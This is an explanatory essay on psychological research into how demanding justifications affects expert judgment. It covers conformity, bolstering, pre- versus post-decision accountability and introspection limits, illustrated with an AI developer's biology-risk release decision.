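# Requiring experts to justify their decisions: effects on the quality of their judgment

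## What a demand to justify is, and how its effects are measured

Many professions require experts to give reasons for their decisions. Auditors document why they accepted a company's accounts, judges write opinions, and regulators explain their rulings. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested whether people judge better when they expect to have to justify their decisions, an expectation they call accountability. They have found that it can make people more careful, but can also push them towards whatever their audience wants to hear. The question now matters to AI developers too, whose decisions about which models are safe to release rest largely on expert judgment.

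One such decision came in November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released a single model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. The company also had to judge how dangerous the model was in biology. Its safety report on the previous version set out two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel ones. Anthropic judged the previous version to be past CB-1 and short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and decided that Mythos 5.2 was also short of CB-2.

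Anthropic relied on human judgment to assess whether a model can replace a rare expert, because no instrument measures this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings from the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Teams worked on set scenarios with the model's help, and graders assessed their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, yet the graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called such assessments "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

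If each grader had known, before opening the first report, that someone would ask for the reasons behind the score, the grader might have read more slowly and rechecked a doubtful step. Or the grader might have guessed which score the questioner hoped for and drifted towards it. The demand might also have made the paragraph under the score longer and changed nothing else.

### What counts as accountability

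*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review that later work still builds on, defines accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to others. A rule requiring experts to justify their decisions therefore creates accountability only if it leads them to expect this. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) breaks the expectation into four parts. The person thinks an evaluation may happen, whether or not it does, thinks an explanation may be necessary, has in mind an audience whose opinion matters, and believes that rewards or penalties depend on the evaluation. Many researchers add that the audience must be someone other than the person deciding, which separates accountability from a private sense of responsibility.

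A written notice may fail to make people expect that they will have to justify their judgments. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* describes three experiments in Dutch university classes and professional workshops. In the first two, with 86 students and 77 regulatory professionals, written instructions told some participants that their judgments would be assessed. The notice had no detectable effect, and debriefings suggested that this was because some people had missed or disregarded it. In the third experiment, with 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers told the accountable group to expect to explain themselves face to face to their peers and professors in the workshop, and this time there were effects. The third group also differed from the others in profession, so the stronger demand may not be the whole explanation, but a written notice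 alone is probably not a reliable way to make people feel accountable.

### The choices inside any demand

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, put the definition as a question: who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules and with what consequences? Anyone who writes a rule requiring justification answers all of it, deliberately or by default. For the Mythos 5.2 judgment the choices would look like this:

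- Who answers. It could be each grader for a score, the staff who turned the scores into a verdict, or the company as a whole. A company can publish hundreds of pages while nobody ever asks an individual grader anything.
- To whom. The audience might be a colleague, a superior, a regulator or the public. It might be friendly or adversarial, and tolerant of dissent or not. The expert may or may not know its views beforehand.
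- When. Under pre-decision accountability the expert knows of the demand before weighing the evidence and taking a position. Under post-decision accountability the expert has to justify a position already taken.
- For what. Process accountability means assessing the expert on how the judgment came about, whatever its result: did the graders work independently, and did they check the reports' claims? Outcome accountability means assessing whether the judgment proved right, however the expert reached it. Hybrid accountability covers both.
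- With what consequences. These run from an awkward meeting to the loss of a job.

Depending on the combination of audience and timing, people conform, criticise their own view before anyone else can, or pile up reasons for a position they already hold, so nobody can say in general whether accountability works. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability is not a single variable and that it almost always influences how people decide, but "it's not always good". The findings that Tetlock and Mellers collect support this. In some experiments, accountable people gave better probability estimates and paid more attention to evidence against their hypothesis. In others, they kept putting money into failing ventures, avoided any option with unclear odds, or let nearly worthless clues distract them.

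### How researchers tell whether judgment improved

"Better judgment" has at least five meanings in this literature, and an experiment usually tests only one or two of them.

| Measure | What the researcher compares | Needs a known right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The judgment with the truth | Yes |
| Calibration | Stated confidence with how often the person is right, over many judgments | Yes |
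| Consistency | Judgments of the same case by different experts, or by one expert on different days | No |
| Resistance to a named bias | Judgments by groups who receive the same facts in, say, a different order | No |
| Integrative complexity | The person's written reasons with a scale from 1 to 7 | No |

The last column matters for AI safety decisions because the right answer is often unavailable. For example, nobody can look up whether Mythos 5.2 replaces a rare expert.

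Accuracy and calibration can come apart. Imagine ten models, one of which crosses some threshold. An expert who puts the probability at 10% for every model has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone trying to find the dangerous one. The Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, penalises this kind of vagueness. If p is the stated probability that an event will happen, and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one forecast is

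(p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))²

which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The expert who says 10% every time scores 0.02 on each of the nine harmless models and 1.62 on the dangerous one, an average of 0.18. One who says 80% for the dangerous model and 5% for each of the others averages about 0.01.

When researchers don't know the right answer, they can still detect an error by varying something that should not affect the judgment. In the Dutch experiments, participants read 18 pieces of evidence about the bankruptcy of a semi-public organisation whose chief executive was suspected of mismanagement. Nine pieces pointed towards guilt and nine away from it. Participants had limited time and could not take notes or turn back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100. In the first two experiments, those who read the incriminating evidence last gave significantly higher ratings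 (p = 0.013), an effect psychologists call recency bias. Every group read the same facts, so the difference is an error whether or not the chief executive was guilty. If anything, the professionals showed slightly more recency bias than the students.

Another bias, the dilution effect, occurs when irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information on a judgment. Researchers test for it by giving one group only the relevant facts and another group the same facts plus irrelevant ones.

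Integrative complexity is the most unusual of the five measures because it scores a person's reasons and ignores their answer. Trained coders read the reasons and score how many sides of the question the text covers and how well it connects them. A text that covers only one side scores 1, one that sets out several sides without relating them scores about 3, and one that explains how the considerations bear on each other scores higher. Researchers like the measure because it reflects effort and open-mindedness, but it is easy to mistake for a measure of accuracy.

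In an invented case, two graders read the same laboratory plan, written by a model. The plan cannot work because its fourth step relies on an enzyme that does not do what is needed. One grader writes "Step four fails" and gives the plan 1 out of 10 for feasibility. The other gives it 6, observing that the literature review is thorough, that the remaining steps are standard, that the enzyme is an unusual choice, and that a skilled team might make up for one weak step where a novice team could not. The second grader's reasons would score far higher for integrative complexity, but the rating is wrong. The thorough literature review raised it despite having no bearing on whether step four would work, which is an example of the dilution effect. The same problem could arise with real plans, since the system card that Mowshowitz quotes faults Mythos 5.2 for citing literature of only shallow relevance.

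In real data, too, accountability can improve some measures and not others. In the third Dutch experiment, the accountable judges and lawyers correctly recalled more of the evidence (p = 0.008) and made fewer factual mistakes (p = 0.027) than those who expected no questions. They were no more likely to weigh the evidence in a connected argument instead of listing unrelated points. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* also reports longer decision times and less recency bias under accountability. But the evidence was designed to favor both sides equally, so the experiment could not show whether accountable people reached more accurate verdicts. Part of the measured gain was also in memory, which matters less to experts who have the file in front of them. The paper argues that memory still affects how people use their files, which seems fair, but this doesn't tell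 us how much of the gain would remain when they can consult the file.

### Who took part in the experiments

The fullest count of this research comes from Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), whose *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments in 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. The team searched five databases for "accountability" together with "experiment", added records from earlier reviews, and screened 6,559 records. This search could have missed studies that use the term "justification" instead, though the earlier reviews will have caught some of them. The team found many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, and warned that findings from behavioural research do not always apply to public administration. A searchable database of all 266 experiments is among the CPA-project's *Research resources*.

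About 83% of this research took place in laboratories and about 73% used students, mostly on unrealistic tasks. If those shares hold for the 266 experiments, about 45 took place outside a laboratory and about 70 used people other than students. A fair number of the included studies are on auditors, and some are on managers, labour arbitrators and police officers. So there is some evidence on working professionals, but not much for any one profession, and none of the 266 experiments is recent enough to concern decisions about present-day AI models.

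This should lower confidence in claims about experts. Effects are consistently larger in student samples than in professional ones, perhaps because students are more compliant, so an average across all studies probably overstates how much a rule requiring justification will help specialists. Specialists may also make fewer careless errors to begin with. In the Dutch comparison, students made twice as many recall errors as professionals, and almost half of the professionals made none, compared with 8% of the students. Recency bias, however, affected both groups.

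Professionals may also respond to accountability differently from laboratory participants. Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found effects that "diverge considerably from those found in the lab". Accountability did not always lead staff to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. Laboratory participants typically meet their audience only once, whereas account managers see the same clients repeatedly.

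Better sampling alone would not show how a new rule requiring justification affects working experts, because most experiments compare people who expect to justify themselves with people who answer to nobody. These experts already answer to managers, colleagues and often a regulator, so the rule adds one more audience. The added effect could be much smaller, or could work against the effects of the others. Field experiments could settle this, but they are scarce even where organisations have relied on accountability for years. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) notes that no earlier field experiment had tested whether accountability reduces discrimination at work, although people often recommend it for that purpose.

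### Two purposes for a record

Organisations usually turn a demand for justification into a document, called a decision record, that is dated and states a decision, the evidence used and the reasons given. A decision record can improve the judgment, because an expert who knows that a record will be made thinks harder or checks more. It can also let outsiders check the judgment afterwards. The psychological experiments deal almost entirely with improving the judgment.

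A record can serve one purpose well and the other badly. The Mythos 5.2 system card may have had a careful process behind it, and Mowshowitz, an outside reader, thought the biology decision was correct. But the passages he quotes give the scores without the score that would have changed the decision, so readers can agree or disagree with Anthropic but cannot check whether it applied its own standard. Conversely, a company could reconstruct its evidence and cut-offs in full a week after a release. Outsiders could then check everything, but the record would come too late to improve the decision. AI developers already have some duties to keep such records, and each duty needs judging against both purposes.

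## Choosing the audience and the moment of the demand

In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that how a demand for justification affects people's thinking depends largely on who the audience is and when the demand comes. He ran many of the experiments on both factors and called his explanation the social contingency model.

### The social contingency model

When Tetlock proposed the model, psychologists mostly studied judgment by giving problems to isolated individuals in laboratories. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, which summarises his 1985 chapter, he wanted to add a view of the decision-maker as a politician with constituents to keep content. He assumed that everyone has to answer to somebody, and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. He also assumed that people avoid mental effort where they can, so they look for the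 easiest way to keep that approval. Which way is easiest depends on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position.

An engineer may have to say whether a damaged bridge can reopen. She has no view yet, but she knows her manager wants traffic moving by Friday. The easiest way to satisfy him is to find that the bridge can reopen. She can do this without lying or even noticing what she is doing, because that answer comes to mind first and nothing pushes her to look for another. Tetlock called this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. It produces conformity, in which people move their stated view towards the one they know the audience holds.

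If she instead has to explain her finding to an outside panel whose views she doesn't know, she can't shift her own view towards theirs. To avoid looking foolish, she has to anticipate objections from either side: that she has overlooked a crack, or that she is closing a sound bridge and sending ambulances the long way round. This is pre-emptive self-criticism, and it is usually what a rule-writer hopes for. In Tetlock's account, people turn to it because they can't take the easier option of adopting the audience's view.

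Suppose an expert told the mayor last week that a bridge was safe, and a panel now asks her why. Changing her mind would make her look weak or incompetent, so she puts most of her effort into finding reasons why she was right, which is called defensive bolstering. She may work as hard and write as much as she would if she were still undecided.

Tetlock acknowledged that real situations mix these conditions. Someone with a rough idea of what an audience thinks may drift towards that guess and also prepare for objections. In the interview with Beck, Tetlock said that some people move towards their audience without realising it, while others make deliberate "elastic-band shifts" and return to their own view once the audience has gone. After an elastic-band shift, the decision record contains a view that its author doesn't hold, and a later reader will usually be unable to tell.

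In a 1983 study by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their opinions to someone with known liberal or conservative views moved their stated positions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. People who expected to justify their opinions to someone whose views they didn't know kept their positions but thought about the issues in more complex ways.

### One experiment on all three responses

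Six years later, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, looked for conformity, self-criticism and bolstering in a single experiment. They asked 325 participants about four controversial policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, capital punishment, and a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons. They randomly assigned each person to one of four audiences:

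- Nobody. The researchers promised anonymity, asked participants to use a code number in place of a name, and said that another institution would analyse the answers.
- Someone with unknown views. Participants learned that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion.
- A liberal. Participants learned the same thing, and also that their discussion partner held consistently liberal views.
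- A conservative. The partner held the opposite views on all four policies.

The researchers also varied the order of two tasks. Some participants first had five minutes to write down their thoughts about each policy, then rated how fair, wise and good it was on 7-point scales. The others gave their ratings first. Accountable participants signed their names, and their partner was going to see the ratings, so a rating committed them to a position.

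Two trained coders then scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. One coder did not know the hypotheses or which group each text came from. The two coders' scores agreed closely (r = 0.87).

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Stated view, thoughts first | Stated view, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
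| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

*Both measures run from 1 to 7. A higher stated view is more liberal.*

Accountability made people's thinking more complex only when they wrote their thoughts first and didn't know their partner's views. These participants had an average complexity score of 2.05, against 1.56 for unaccountable people (p < 0.001). Their thoughts were also less one-sided, with about 75% falling on the writer's dominant side on a typical issue, compared with 82% among unaccountable people.

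When participants took a stand first, an audience with unknown views lowered the complexity of their thinking instead of raising it. They scored 1.39, against 1.64 for people who answered to nobody (p < 0.01). Complexity was also lower among those facing a liberal or a conservative. Unaccountable participants scored about the same whether or not they took a stand first, so taking a stand narrowed people's thinking only when they also expected to defend it to someone.

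Participants who thought first and knew their partner's views conformed to them. Their average score, where higher meant more liberal, was 5.49 with a liberal partner and 4.37 with a conservative one, compared with 4.80 with no audience. Both shifts were statistically significant. The shift towards the liberal partner was larger, probably because most participants already leaned liberal. Participants wrote 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and the researchers suspected that this liberal climate made people reluctant to move to the right.

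In both orders, every accountable participant in this experiment learned about the discussion before giving any opinion, a detail that summaries often omit. The researchers compared reflection before commitment with reflection after it, so their results don't show what happens when people learn only after taking a position that they will have to defend it.

A company may tell its staff months ahead that they will have to justify every release decision, but give them a form with the verdict box above the reasons box. Staff who fill in the boxes in order are then in the same position as the participants who took a stand first, despite the early notice. Putting the reasons first takes no extra work, but it helps only if people fill in that part before they make up their minds, which no form can guarantee.

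Participants conformed to their partner's views only when they had time to think before rating the policies. Those who rated them straight away averaged 4.71 with a liberal partner, 4.67 with a conservative one and 4.64 with no audience, and the differences were not significant. This surprised the researchers, who had expected conformity to be more or less automatic. They concluded that participants with time to think had used it to imagine how their partner saw the issues, and had absorbed some of that view. When the researchers adjusted statistically for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had written, the shift shrank but did not disappear.

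Judging by this experiment, giving staff longer to reflect so that they don't simply agree with the boss could make the problem worse if they already know what the boss thinks. They may come back with better arguments for the boss's view and sincerely believe them. If the audience's view can't be hidden, it might work better to collect a quick rating from each expert before any discussion or preparation. The rating would have to stay private, because a signed one that the audience will see creates the commitment that led to bolstering. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in the experiment went through this combination of steps.

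It is unclear how far the results apply to expert judgment. The policy questions had no right answers to check the ratings against. The participants were students who expected to meet another participant with no power over them.

The differences were also small in terms of what people actually wrote. One participant who scored 1 called capital punishment barbaric and considered nothing else. One who scored 3 was torn, because some crimes seemed to deserve death but courts can convict the innocent. Even in the best group, then, the average text fell about halfway between these two. Relative to how much people differed from each other, on the other hand, the effect was large. For two groups of similar size, the reported test statistic, F(1, 80) = 15.51, implies a standardised difference of about

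d ≈ 2 × √(15.51 / 80) ≈ 0.88

or nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation. So the arrangement reliably changed how people thought, but it turned one-sided writers into slightly less one-sided writers.

The researchers also gave everyone personality questionnaires. They expected rigid thinkers to bolster more, and people anxious about their public image to conform more, but found neither. Socially anxious people were more self-critical when they didn't know their partner's views, and bolstered more when they had already taken a stand and faced a conservative. These results are weak evidence that arranging the demand well matters more than choosing people of the right temperament. The evidence is weak partly because, as the researchers acknowledged, detecting such differences would take a more powerful design.

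### When the expert learns of the demand

In a different study, also from 1983, Tetlock varied the timing of the demand. Participants read the evidence in a murder trial, and those who expected no questions showed a primacy effect: the evidence they read first influenced them too much, so it mattered whether the incriminating evidence came early or late. Lerusse (2024) reports in *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians* that this effect disappeared among people who learned of the demand before they saw the evidence, while learning of it afterwards made no difference. Accountable participants also recalled the evidence better, according to Tetlock and Boettger (1989) in *Accountability*.

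A late demand for justification probably fails to improve judgment because it can't change how the expert has already read the evidence. By then the expert has formed an impression, passed quickly over whatever didn't fit it, and forgotten some of the rest, so only the explanation can still be improved.

In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to another 16. One group made its predictions anonymously. Another learned before seeing the first set of answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing them. The group told beforehand made more accurate predictions than the other two, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. They also described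 the test-takers in more complex terms, which Tetlock and Boettger report accounted for the gains.

This is better evidence than the 1989 experiment provides that pre-decision accountability improves people's judgments as well as the reasons they give for them. More complex thinking does not always help, though, because it can strengthen the dilution effect. Across the studies, early notice seems necessary for a benefit, but it is not sufficient, because some participants in the 1989 experiment who knew about the discussion from the start still conformed or bolstered.

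The bias that early notice removed in the murder-trial experiment does not always occur. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. Those who read a whole set before judging it were unaffected by which side came first. Those who gave a new judgment after every piece were swayed by whichever side came last, putting the probability of guilt at 0.67 on average when the prosecution finished and 0.48 when the defence did. This resembles the recency bias in the Dutch experiments with regulators and is the reverse of what Tetlock found. A decision record that requires a new verdict after each test result might therefore introduce recency bias.

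Lerusse also tested a demand for reasons on working decision-makers, 1,291 local politicians in Belgium. They read information about the performance of a municipality's primary schools, with either the good or the bad results first, and rated from 0 to 100 how necessary it was to prioritise improving them. The order made no difference to the ratings, so there was no bias for the demand to correct. Politicians who had to justify their decision paid more attention to the evidence, but the amount of attention they paid did not influence their decisions.

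More attention can accompany worse reasoning. Lerusse describes an earlier study in which a demand for justification increased politicians' attention by 21% but also made them more likely to reason towards conclusions they already favoured. Politicians tend to have already taken public positions on an issue, so the social contingency model would predict some bolstering of those positions. Experts who have published on a question, or built the system they are assessing, may be similarly committed before they are required to give a verdict.

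### Professionals who know their audience

In Brown's simulated advertising meeting, the accountable staff seemed to write for people whose preferences they already knew. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown first collected each person's private judgments of 12 advertisements, then handed out consumer research and asked them to predict numerically how much consumers would like each one. Only some of the staff expected to have to justify their predictions, and the research was more informative for some than for others.

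Accountable staff in the research and account departments gave the data more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, while accountable creative staff gave it less. Each group was probably moving towards the approach its own supervisors respected, which was to rely on numbers in the research and account departments and on empathy and personal judgment in the creative department. Brown called this "policy bolstering" and warned that it could make it harder for a mixed group to agree.

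An expert may have a different audience in mind from the one a rule names. If an AI developer required its safety researchers and product managers to justify their decisions to the same committee, each might still write for the head of their own department. The committee's request would then push the two groups' reasons further apart.

Brown did find some benefit. Accountable staff who received uninformative research relied more on their own judgment, which suggests that they had read it closely enough to see that it was of little use. But accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. In Tetlock and Kim's experiment, early notice had made people's confidence better matched to their accuracy, and it isn't clear why the results differ. Brown's staff were experienced professionals whose departments had settled opinions about how to judge an advertisement,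 so perhaps having to justify their predictions reminded them of a method they trusted and made them trust it more.

Research on auditing has tested the effect of a superior's opinion more directly. Firms have moved towards reviewing audits while they are under way, so junior auditors learn their superiors' views earlier. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a company was likely to stay in business (a going-concern task). Some learned the view of the partner, the senior auditor in charge, before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it early gave final judgments closer to the partner's and rated the individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view.

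The ratings of individual pieces of evidence are the more worrying result for anyone who relies on records. If a junior auditor deferred to the partner only in the final verdict, a careful reader might notice that the evidence pointed the other way. But when the partner's view has influenced the rating of every item, each one seems to support the conclusion independently, and the record gives outsiders more assurance than it should.

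In a second experiment, Wilks found that auditors only partly anticipate this effect. They expected subordinates to agree with their superiors, but did not expect them to agree even more when they learned the superior's view earlier. A reviewer who does not anticipate this added agreement would see no reason to hold back an opinion and would put too much trust in the agreement that followed.

A general expectation of review may not protect experts against this kind of distortion. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* examined a related habit, in which people who tentatively prefer one option read new information as favouring it. The paper reports that both professions did this substantially, though auditors did so less. Accountability resembling a supervisor's review reduced salespeople's distortion somewhat but had no effect on auditors' distortion, perhaps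 because auditors already work under constant review.

### Keeping a view unknown inside a firm

Everything so far favours an audience whose views the expert doesn't know, but such an audience is hard to find in a firm. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out that most laboratory experiments on assessing people's procedures were artificially vague, because participants had no idea what their evaluators considered a good way to decide. Employees generally do know, because organisations have rules, routines and examples of past decisions that were well received. A demand for reasons may then just lead employees to copy accepted practice, even when it is bad, because it is the easiest to defend.

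Still, an audience's view may not have to be completely unknown. In the 1989 experiment, participants who knew nothing about their partner could have made a reasonable guess, since most people around them were liberal. Even so, their average stated view was 4.68, close to the 4.80 of people who answered to nobody, and their thinking was the most complex of any group. Having a vague sense of what an audience probably thinks seems to be much less harmful than being told. This is encouraging for firms, although students guessing about a stranger have less at stake than employees guessing about the person who sets their pay.

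The easiest step is for superiors to keep their opinions to themselves until subordinates have rated the evidence. Wilks's results support this directly, and it needs no new staff. It works less well where people can infer the opinion from something else. If a chief executive has promised customers a launch date, staff can infer a preference for launching even if the executive says nothing about whether the model is safe. They can infer the same from a manager who has never accepted a recommendation to delay. Rule-writers therefore need to look at deadlines and targets as well as at what managers say.

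Experts need to know what counts as adequate evidence, and a reviewer can publish that standard in full without revealing an opinion on the case. The firm can also pick a reviewer from outside the team only after the expert has submitted the analysis, which would make it harder for the expert to tailor the analysis to the reviewer than to a familiar manager. Nobody seems to have tested whether experts still criticize their own reasoning when they know the standard but not the reviewer's opinion. They might learn to meet the standard and do no more.

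Where views are common knowledge, another option is an audience whose members disagree with each other. In a 1985 chapter, Tetlock singled out "multiple advocacy", Alexander George's proposal for structured debate among advocates from different parts of an organisation, as especially worth investigating. George considered it crucial that the advocates not know what the top leaders thought. Someone who faces two opposed camps can't satisfy both by agreeing with one, and may have to think harder about how the considerations fit together. But they may also avoid deciding. In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green et al. (2000) studied tactics that include passing the decision to someone else, procrastinating and leaving the situation. A rule that relies on opposed audiences therefore needs a deadline and a named person who has to decide.

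In the interview with Beck, Tetlock said that asking people to justify their decisions helps only if they respect the audience, don't know its views, and don't feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. According to the research review Beck and Tetlock discussed, people think more openly for an audience they believe to be well informed and interested in accuracy. When they think an audience has no right to influence them, they may assert their own views more strongly or stop making an effort. A regulator runs this risk when it sends generalists to question specialists, even if the generalists are neutral.

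The wording of a request can affect how experts imagine their audience. Patil and colleagues compare "justify/defend your views" with "help us to understand why you see things as you do", and note that changing one or two words can turn a polite request into a categorical demand. Researchers don't yet fully know how much such signals affect decisions. People don't necessarily resent being asked to justify their views, though. In the 1989 experiment, accountable participants felt more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a 7-point scale), but they also said they liked the experiment more (4.16 against 3.37).

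Tetlock told Beck that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" had made people more self-critical and more resistant to bias, and that most forms did not improve judgment. He was also wary of extrapolating from laboratory results because, outside the lab, decision-makers and their audiences try to influence each other.

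## Asking for reasons after the decision

Suppose an AI developer releases a model on Monday, and on Friday its lawyers ask the manager who approved the release to write down why. The memo comes too late to improve the decision, so its value depends on what later readers can learn from it. Writing it may make the manager more committed to the decision, which matters if bad news arrives the following week. The manager may also leave out mistakes, though they might admit them to a more forgiving reader. Finally, the manager may honestly give reasons that had little to do with the decision, and a more forgiving reader wouldn't help with this because the manager can't report reasons they don't know about.

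### Becoming more committed

The students who bolstered their opinions in the 1989 experiment had nothing further to decide, but most professional decisions lead to others. The manager who approved the release will probably have a say in whether to withdraw the model, and having just listed reasons for releasing it may make withdrawal harder. In an interview with Beck, Tetlock gave the example of President Lyndon Johnson during the Vietnam War and said that administrations responsible for a policy tend to "dig in and bolster", though some retreat and cut their losses.

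In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw reported that people invested more in a failing course of action when they were personally responsible for its bad results. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Staw attributed it partly to people's need to look competent to themselves and others. If that is right, asking people to justify a decision just after it has gone wrong could make them invest more in it.

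Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project was losing money. It helped to make a bad result less threatening, or to set a minimum target beforehand and change policy if the project missed it. People who had to answer for how they decided also invested less in the losing project, while people who had to answer for the result tended to invest more. Someone who will be questioned only about the result may see further investment as the last chance of a good one.

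The finding about accountability has not held up, however. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate it in two experiments. The first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, and the second used a stronger demand for accountability and more participants. Neither form of accountability had any effect in either experiment. This is the only replication listed on the *Deescalation strategies* page of FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas of attempts to repeat well-known studies.

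Escalation itself is also less certain than its fame suggests. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page, on Staw's 1976 study, lists a 2022 replication with mixed results. The preregistered replications in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported Staw's claim about personal responsibility. Participants in such experiments don't have careers at stake, so weak effects in the laboratory don't rule out strong ones in a firm. But there is better evidence that asking for reasons after a decision makes those reasons more one-sided than that it makes people put more money into a failing project.

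Minimum targets may be the more useful part of the 1992 results, because the failed replication tested accountability but not targets. On release day, the manager could write down which result would lead the company to withdraw the model. If the manager waited until Friday, when early reports were coming in, it would be tempting to choose a threshold that the model had already passed.

### Leaving out mistakes

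In experiments by Markman and Tetlock (2000), people who were accountable for their decision process put less money into investments that had nearly failed than people who were accountable only for results. They were also less satisfied with their decisions after nearly losing. So the kind of accountability people face can influence whether they treat a near miss as a warning or as a success.

Morris and Moore (2000), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, studied narrow escapes among pilots. They reasoned that pilots learn from a close call by imagining how they could have made it go better, for example "if I had checked the fuel before descending, I would have had time to go round again". A pilot who thinks only "if the controller had spoken more clearly" learns less about flying. Morris and Moore expected pilots who answered to superiors in an organisation to have fewer of these self-critical thoughts,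 and therefore to draw fewer lessons.

Morris and Moore first analysed reports in a NASA database, which experienced pilots had written after dangerous incidents. Pilots who were accountable to an organisation drew fewer lessons of this kind than those who were not. The reports alone couldn't show that accountability was the cause, because pilots who work for an organisation probably differ from other pilots in what they fly and how they were trained. So Morris and Moore also randomly assigned college students to different conditions of accountability in a flight simulator, and saw the same pattern. Students in a simulator are a poor substitute for airline captains, but each study makes up for the other's main weakness.

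Accountability made the pilots less self-critical. This fits the social contingency model, because the pilots were explaining past actions to superiors who could affect their careers.

Morris and Moore think accountability makes pilots less likely to have self-critical thoughts, which is more troubling than pilots concealing mistakes they know about. If they are right, a promise of no punishment made after the report arrives may come too late, because the pilot has already decided that they could have done little differently.

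*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* analyzes 2,208 voluntary reports by commercial pilots in Europe. The number of reports varied with the kind of failure, and learning opportunities were especially scarce for incidents caused by pilots' bad decisions. Pilots may find it easier to admit to pressing the wrong switch than to poor judgment. Almost every mistake in an AI safety decision would be one of judgment, so similar reports from AI developers might be least informative about the mistakes that matter most. Nobody knows what the pilots who chose not to report would have written.

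Confidential reporting helped airlines learn from incidents. An AI developer could copy this by sending accounts of near misses to a team that has no influence over the author's pay or promotion, but a regulator or the public may then never see them. Using the same document both for learning and for deciding whom to blame would probably be a mistake.

### Giving reasons that did not drive the decision

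Even experts with nothing to fear may not know why they decided as they did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On this view, people asked for a reason look for a plausible cause of the judgment and report that. They answer correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and something they expect to matter. Otherwise they name something else, often without hesitation.

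Much of the evidence came from experiments that changed people's behaviour without changing what they said about themselves. In one, people with a fear of snakes listened to a sound they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up when they saw a slide warning of an electric shock and stayed steady when they saw snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sound but thought it was irrelevant noise. But their answers about how frightened they were of snakes did not change. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to researchers who had run such experiments to ask how strongly people's statements correlated with their behaviour. Only three replied with the figures, and all three correlations were close to zero.

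In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, participants wrote essays against their own views, and their views then shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, before the essay, they reported their new opinion as the one they had always held. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. So a manager who writes in a record after the decision that the model "seemed safe from the start" may be sincere but wrong.

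Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, caught people giving reasons for a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Counting those who later mentioned a suspicion raised the share to at most 26%.

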